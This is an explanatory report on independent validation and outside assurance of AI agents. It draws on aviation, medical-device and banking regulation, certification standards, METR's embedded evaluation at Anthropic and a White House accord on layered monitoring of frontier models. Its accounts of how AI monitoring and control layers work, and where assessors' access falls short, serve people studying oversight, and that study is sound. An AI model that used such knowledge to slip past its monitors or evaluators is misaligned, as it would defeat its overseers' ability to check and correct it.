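Collins presumably had another advantage, because the engineers could run the old algorithm to get the correct answer for any test input. The refund agent's validation team has to pay people to work out the correct answers.

The European rules for AI in aviation and the industry's own standard are both unfinished. EASA wrote its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not answered them as of September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics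 and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA's June 2026 concept paper goes further than the proposed rules, with guidance on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and more advanced automation.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aerospace industry, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They set up a committee for this work in 2019, according to the committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee's 2021 *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* outlined what such a standard would need. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with target publication dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning.

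### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before companies can sell them. A company that significantly changes its device afterwards normally has to submit it again, which is a burden if it wants to retrain its software regularly.

A predetermined change control plan reduces that burden. The company describes its intended changes in the original application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

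Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of such a plan. The company lists the planned changes, describes how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early example. The software guides users in moving an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In one study, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients. Expert cardiologists judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the heart's main pumping chamber, and 92.5% good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes that specifies the metrics, acceptance criteria and methods of analysis, so the company had to decide what would count as an acceptable new version before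 it built one.

A study of 240 patients is far too small to support a claim like the airline's 1 in 1,000. It can be enough for this device because a doctor will usually notice a blurred picture and can order another scan. For the airline, though, a passenger's money may be gone before anybody notices a wrong refund.

The airline could agree on a similar plan with an outside assessor:

| Planned change | Agreed test | What would need a new review |
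|---|---|---|
| New fare rules for existing tickets | 2,995 different requests in each condition, with new correct answers | A new kind of ticket |
| A newer version of the same supplier's model | The same test, plus a check that wrong refusals still meet their target | A model from another supplier |
| A prompt that asks for shorter replies | The same test, plus a search of the logs for skipped steps | A prompt that gives the agent a new task |

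The plan excludes raising the agent's payment limit, because larger payments change the harm a failure can do. Under the plan, the airline doesn't need a new review, but it still has to do all the testing because the reliability claim lapses with every change.

The acceptance criteria also need a fixed reference point. If a plan allows each version to be up to 1 percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could reduce accuracy from 95% to 85% even though each one passed. Comparing each version with the originally authorised one would prevent this.

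### Banking

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, how much a security is worth and which payments look fraudulent. For 15 years the main US guidance on checking these models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks.

The guidance, as published by the OCC (2011), has three core elements. Validators examine whether the model's design makes sense, the bank monitors the model in use, and it compares the model's predictions with what later happened. For example, a bank that predicted defaults on 2% of its loans would check how many borrowers stopped paying.

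Validators should generally be people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result. The guidance recommends judging their independence by "actions and outcomes", including cases where the bank changed a model because of what the validators found.

Banks should also record overrides, when staff reject a model's output. Frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision. If staff at the airline corrected 40 of the agent's proposed refunds in a week, the corrections would be worth studying even if the airline paid no wrong refunds.

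The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It states in a footnote that generative and agentic AI models "are not within the scope of this guidance" because they are novel and evolving rapidly. Other AI models remain covered.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Validators generally have no part in building or using the model | Reviewers need enough independence to be objective, but rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
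| Frequency | Review of every model at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Use before validation | Allowed with other controls when the bank can't complete the checks, for example for lack of data | Allowed in some cases, such as an urgent business need, with attention to limits and monitoring |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

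Its definition of a model also leaves out software that follows fixed rules. If a bank ran the refund agent, both the agent and the payment service that checks it would fall outside the guidance. But the same footnote tells banks to use their existing risk management to choose controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence*. The OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework judges risk by the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people supervise it. The OCC (2026) points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

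Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, and that banks may adapt validation to systems that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. Both points matter for agents. The framework creates no enforceable requirements. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have a new set of AI questions and risk tiers for their examiners.

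### What transfers to a general-purpose agent

| Sector | What the company has to show | Who can demand it | Main evidence | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | No unreasonable risk from faults or from the limits of the design | An approval authority before sale in the EU; mainly the federal regulator, after sale, in the United States | Hazard analysis, scenario tests, a safety case and crash records | The maker checks whether the approval still applies, or issues a recall |
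| Aviation | The software meets its requirements and does nothing unintended | EASA or the FAA, before use | Requirements traced to code and tests, with learning assurance proposed for neural networks | The company analyses the effects and renews the affected evidence |
| Medicine | The device is safe and effective for its intended use | The FDA, before sale for many devices | Performance tests and, for some devices, clinical studies | A new submission, unless an authorised plan covers the change |
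| Banking | The model performs as expected and the bank understands its limits | Bank examiners, usually after the model is in use | Independent validation, monitoring and comparison with real outcomes | The bank decides how much to validate again |

The refund agent is an easier case because it has one job, whereas a general-purpose agent might book travel, edit files and send emails for anyone who asks. The developer of a general-purpose agent can still copy any practice that depends only on the company's own decisions, such as having independent people validate each version, separating tool faults from errors that occur when every tool works, and deciding in advance how to test planned changes. The developer can also start with tasks where mistakes do little harm, as Collins did with its altitude advice.

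Other practices only work for systems with a narrow function. The FDA can approve changes to a heart scanner's software in advance because everybody agrees on what a usable image is. No single measure defines acceptable output for an agent that books hotels and rewrites contracts. EASA's requirement for data that suit the operating conditions also depends on a narrow function, because the developer of a general-purpose agent can't list those conditions. Such an agent would therefore need a separate reliability claim for each important task.

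Companies have more reason to keep their promises when a licensing body can enforce them. A company that breaks its authorised change plan has to answer to the FDA, while an airline that ignores a plan it wrote for itself may face no consequences. A contract can supply some of this pressure. For example, an insurer could refuse to pay for losses caused by a version that had not passed the agreed tests.

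Long failure records are the hardest thing to copy from these fields. Engineers know how often common electronic parts fail, police reports show how often people crash, and banks have decades of data on unpaid loans. But few companies know how often their staff pay the wrong refund. The airline could measure its staff's error rate within months, but a developer whose agent does hundreds of different jobs would need a comparable measurement for each one.

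One reason to copy these industries is that they have already made many of the mistakes. They learned to have someone other than the builder validate a system, and to examine a change before relying on evidence from before it. Neither lesson depends on how the software works. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure that AI systems in banks operate safely. If each AI company invented its own methods instead, outsiders would find them harder to compare.

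The first objection is that these processes are too slow. The joint aviation standard has taken seven years so far. If a supplier replaced an agent's model every six months, the agent would have used 14 models in that time. A yearly review, the minimum under SR 11-7, is also too slow by itself. If an update raised the refund agent's serious failures from 1 to 3 per 1,000 just after a review, the agent could make about 2,190 of them before the next review, compared with 730 at the target rate. But SR 11-7 also called for continuing monitoring and for validation after material changes.

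A more serious objection is that these sectors' existing rules may not suit generative AI. EASA has left it for later, and the US banking agencies removed it from their main guidance on models, so these experienced regulators evidently have the same doubt. But leaving these systems out means that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about agents by themselves, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI (OCC, 2026).

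Copying these industries' methods can also give false reassurance. Aviation's methods have an excellent record on software that engineers can trace line by line, but that record is little evidence that a language model with similar paperwork is reliable. A company that adopts the procedures but lacks the regulator, the failure data or the narrow function may look as careful as an aircraft maker while knowing much less about its product.

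The objections to adopting a whole sector's rules are strong, but they are much weaker for independent validation or an agreed change plan, which cost little and don't require anyone to understand a model's weights. A developer can also restrict what an agent can do so that methods designed for narrow functions become usable. For example, a general-purpose assistant might discuss anything with a passenger but move money only through a refund function with its own defined operating conditions, payment limit and tests.

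## Checks by independent auditors and assessors

A company that buys hundreds of flights a year from the invented airline for its staff has only the airline's word that version 8 of the refund agent passed its tests. The airline's validation team is separate from the team that built the agent, but it still works for the airline. No regulator demands the evidence, so the customer may ask for an outside check. A seller can call almost any such check "independent verification", even though the checks examine very different things.

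| Check | What the outsider examines | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a management system | Procedures and records, against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The airline runs its AI work in an organised way | How often the agent fails |
| Product testing | The agent's behaviour on a set of requests | The tested version met the criteria on those requests | Other versions and untested conditions |
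| Accountant's assurance report | A statement by the airline's management, and samples of the records behind it | The statement contains no important errors | Anything the statement omits |
| Assessors inside the company | Internal data, staff and decisions, over weeks or months | The company's public account matches its private one | Whatever the company withholds |

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. Suppose the airline's management states that from January to June its payment service rejected every refund request that lacked an identity check. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion that the statement is correct in all important respects. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and reports only having found nothing to suggest that the statement is wrong. American accountants call the first an examination and the second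 a review.

Neither level is a statistical confidence level. If the accountant checks 60 refunds and finds that each had an identity check, the sample rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 5%. The airline's limit is about 50 times lower. An agent that skipped the check in 3 refunds out of 1,000 would pass this test about five times in six. The sample may still serve its purpose, because the accountant also examines how the payment service enforces the rule, and ordinary software usually treats the same case the same way every time, but it would be poor evidence about the language model.

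For technology companies, the best-known report of this kind is SOC 2, which uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include processing integrity, which means complete and accurate processing. An airline could therefore have a clean SOC 2 report that doesn't address wrong refunds.

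A product tester can run new requests or recheck the airline's own results. New requests are better evidence but take more work, because somebody has to determine the correct answers. Rechecking takes less work but can easily miss a rare mistake. One overlooked serious failure among the 2,995 requests in a condition is enough to undo the claim for that condition, and a tester who regrades 300 of them has only a 10% chance of finding it. If the airline had overlooked 20, the chance of finding at least one would be about 88%. A small recheck can therefore expose careless grading, but it can't confirm that there were no failures. The tester could run separate software over all 2,995 logs and have people review only the cases the software can't judge.

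### Reading a certificate

Suppose the airline sends its customer a certificate from a testing firm. These are its main entries:

| Entry | On the certificate | What the customer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Refund requests in English | Nothing about other languages |
| Version | Version 7, with its model, prompt and tools | Nothing about version 8, which now pays the refunds |
| Period | Tests from 1 to 14 March, certificate valid for a year | The results describe two weeks in March |
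| Criteria | The airline's refund policy | A correct payment without an identity check may have counted as a success |
| Tests performed | 500 ordinary requests, no serious failures | The failure rate was probably below about 6 in 1,000 |
| Exclusions | Tool faults and changed data formats | Nothing about two of the four conditions in the claim |

Even if every entry is true, the certificate supports almost none of the airline's claim. Even for version 7 and ordinary requests, 500 tests are only about a sixth of the number needed. The certificate also leaves out reworded requests without listing them as an exclusion, so the customer would notice the gap only by comparing the certificate with the claim line by line.

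The expiry date is the entry most likely to mislead, because the airline's claim lapses when anybody changes the model, prompt, tools or fare rules, even if the one-year certificate has not expired. The customer should ask which version is handling refunds today, and whether the testing firm would withdraw the certificate after a change. It should also find out who chose the 500 requests. If the airline supplied them, the team that built the agent may have tuned it on the same ones.

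### Rules for the checkers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, on matters such as what auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. Under the general standard, a certifier that helped an organisation set up its management system must wait at least two years before certifying it. Certificates normally last three years, with at least one check a year in between.

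National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, assess certifiers against these standards. Unaccredited firms can usually sell certificates too, so the customer should look up the certifier in the accreditation body's register and check that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation makes the certificate better evidence about the airline's procedures, but the agent could go through dozens of versions during the certificate's three-year term.

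ISO/IEC 42007, still a draft, is meant for people who design certification schemes for AI systems. A scheme sets the rules for a certificate, such as what the assessor tests, which results count as a pass and how long the certificate lasts. A scheme for refund agents would have to define a serious failure, set the number of test requests and list the changes that end a certificate. The airline can't obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42007, because the draft covers schemes and contains no pass mark for agents. But the draft could help a trade association write a scheme that several airlines use, and a customer could then compare the airlines' results.

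### AIUC-1 and the accountants

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from AIUC, the AI insurer. Its requirements cover six areas, which are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The reliability requirements address invented answers and unsafe use of tools, and they include tests by an outside party. AIUC-1 is more relevant to the airline's claim than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because testers examine what the agent does.

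In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai (2026), who heads an assessment firm, writes in the opinion article *Schellman CEO* that the offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and that testers repeat the technical tests every quarter.

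The combination makes sense because an accountant can establish that the airline reviews every version before release, while a technical tester can find out whether misleading requests can fool the agent. Quarterly tests are also clearly better than yearly ones, but the refund agent handles about 180,000 requests between one quarterly test and the next, so the airline would still need its own failure chart.

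AIUC's business gives it mixed incentives. An insurer that covers the agents it certifies loses money when they fail, so it has a good reason to be strict. But AIUC also benefits when more companies adopt its standard, and a very strict standard would put some of them off. Customers can't tell from the certificate's name which incentive has had more influence, so they should ask how many requests the testers ran and what they counted as a failure.

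### The British roadmap

The British government tried to develop a market for such checks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, which together contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected growth to over £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to the use of AI. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of this market.

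The roadmap's main proposals were an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to develop a code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information assessors need. These address real gaps, since buyers now have few ways to tell whether an assessor is competent. The market figures, including the count of 524 companies, don't measure the quality of the assessments being sold.

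The government website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The label doesn't show whether the present government has kept, changed or dropped the plans, so a company shouldn't present the roadmap as current policy. A company also shouldn't claim to have met the roadmap, because it set out plans for the market and no requirements for a product.

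### An assessment method from Carnegie Mellon

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a more complete method than most. They want assessors to examine both how an organisation built a system and what the system does. The method has four parts, which an assessor could apply to the refund agent:

- A responsibility matrix shows who should do what at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it. An empty cell might reveal that nobody at the airline checks new fare rules before the agent uses them.
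- An interview protocol lists questions for each group, including managers, developers, users and the people whom the system affects. For the airline, that last group includes passengers who never received their refunds.
- A maturity matrix is a rubric for comparing the organisation's practices and results with good practice at each stage.
- A report template, modelled on accountants' reports, sets out the findings and recommends improvements.

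Kim and colleagues distinguish assurance from auditing. In their usage, an audit examines results after release and looks for violations, while assurance also covers the process, runs throughout development and aims to improve the system. Accountants use the words differently and treat an audit as one kind of assurance. A buyer should therefore pay more attention to the work an assessor did than to what the assessor calls it.

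The researchers tried their method on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is sound, usable and able to find problems specific to each system, but say it needs larger and longer studies.

This validation can establish very little. A method that worked on only one system in four would succeed in both of two trials about 6% of the time, even if someone else judged the results. The people who designed this method also applied it, and they didn't compare it with an experienced auditor working without it. The interviews recorded experts' opinions of the method, not whether it finds faults. Kim and colleagues themselves define effectiveness as a causal link between using a method and getting the desired result, and two trials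 without a comparison can't show that link.

They also don't try to show that a better process leads to a better system, so a high maturity score for the airline would not replace test results. A more informative trial would plant known faults in several systems, give half of the assessors the new method and count the faults each group found.

### Assessors inside AI companies

An assessor who visits for a few days mainly sees what the company has prepared. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal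 AI Tools* (2026).

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove non-public information, but METR can disclose that Anthropic did so and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material.

The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not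 have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they still can't check the reasoning behind the estimate. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

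METR's access had other limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and Brinsa notes that METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models. In the airline example, this would be like reading the logs and interviewing the validation team without sending the agent any refund requests.

Even so, inside access revealed doubts at Anthropic that the public could not have found. In August the company's public risk report stated firmly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version included the view that the company might plausibly have passed that factor. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

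METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier risk report on AI automating research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. The report's faults included counting a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

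A company could also ask an assessor to delay publication, which can matter as much as redaction. Suppose an assessor finds that version 8 of the refund agent sometimes pays twice, and the airline asks for three months to fix the fault. A short delay may be justified, because publication would show dishonest passengers how to get a second payment. But after three months the airline might be running version 9, and everyone who relied on version 8 would have done so without the warning. A fair agreement would set a maximum delay and require the airline to limit the agent in the meantime.

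SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because it lacks independence and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

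The article appeared in September, before Anthropic announced METR's access and before METR published the two November documents. METR's public disagreements are some evidence that these ties have not stopped it from speaking out, although nobody can know what a reviewer with weaker ties would have written. The point about authority still stands. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the company can ask evaluators to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

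An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR's access has since grown, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

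### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the six companies promised to use outside assessors. The two-page agreement covers companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, so it places no duty on the airline. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

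The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The clause on the third layer, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), requires companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

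The last three words limit what the assessment can show, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose the airline intended its monitor to review 100 refund requests a day. An assessor could truthfully report that the monitor operates as intended, even though a threefold rise in serious failures would go unnoticed for about a month. To be useful to outsiders, the assessment would also have to consider whether the intended controls are good enough. The clause also doesn't require the assessor to publish anything.

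Desai instead criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the main risks fall outside it. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of the assessors' work.

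Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. The gap is still real, since anyone can read the accord and see that the definitions are missing. The remedy calls for more caution, because accreditation and formal qualifications would favour established firms like Schellman over small research groups, which include some of the people who best understand how models fail. Desai does accept that technical evaluators and assurance professionals bring different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

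According to Mascellino, the signatories accept that these measures may eventually make sense as law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a House discussion draft from June, already contains a section on audits by "independent verification" organisations. A law could specify who qualifies as an assessor, which each company decides for itself under a voluntary promise.

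### Payment, choice, access, publication and liability

In most outside checks, the organisation under review chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor who fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment, published in 2013, on auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually hired their own auditors. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

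The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much random assignment alone would achieve. Pollution has a correct reading that a second visitor can measure, and a refund has a correct answer that a second tester can check. The result is therefore more relevant to the airline than to an assessor judging whether a model might someday cause a catastrophe. The airline's customer could copy part of the design by itself choosing the testing firm, or by having a second firm repeat 200 of the tests.

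METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from Anthropic, although Bot Mutiny reports that the company gave METR free use of its models for the work. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. Donors have interests too, but METR would keep its income if it lost Anthropic's goodwill. It would still lose its access, a serious loss because its reports depend on it.

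Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is working with the consultancy Accenture to build up this kind of evaluation, and reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want the technology to look safe. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

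An assessor needs both skill and good access to the system. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. For the refund agent, an assessor would need the complete logs, the results of failed tests and a copy of version 8 that can't reach the live payment service. The assessor should be able to choose which logs to examine, because the airline could otherwise supply only those that show the agent working well.

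The airline has to agree to publication before it sees the results. If it waits, it will be tempted to publish only favourable reports, and customers who see only those will think that agents are more reliable than they are. The airline could promise to release the assessor's summary whatever the findings, leaving out only passengers' details and faults the airline hasn't yet repaired. If it removes anything else, the assessor should be free to tell readers which conclusions they can no longer check, as METR did.

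Liability is the least developed of these matters for AI. An accountant who signs a negligent report can face a lawsuit and lose the right to practise, though often only the client and other named readers can rely on the report. Certifiers commonly limit their liability by contract. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a certification body was checking its quality system. The court held that the certifier had no general duty to inspect the implants or make unannounced visits, but had to act if it had evidence that the implants might not meet the legal requirements. National law would decide whether patients could claim damages from the certifier.

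A passenger with a wrong refund would have an even weaker claim against a certifier that had looked only at the airline's procedures, and would do better to pursue the airline, as Moffatt did. The corporate customer has more bargaining power and could ask for the right to rely on the test report and for the testing firm to accept liability up to a stated sum. A firm that had run 500 ordinary requests on version 7 would probably refuse to accept liability for version 8, and the customer could infer from that refusal how little the certificate covers.
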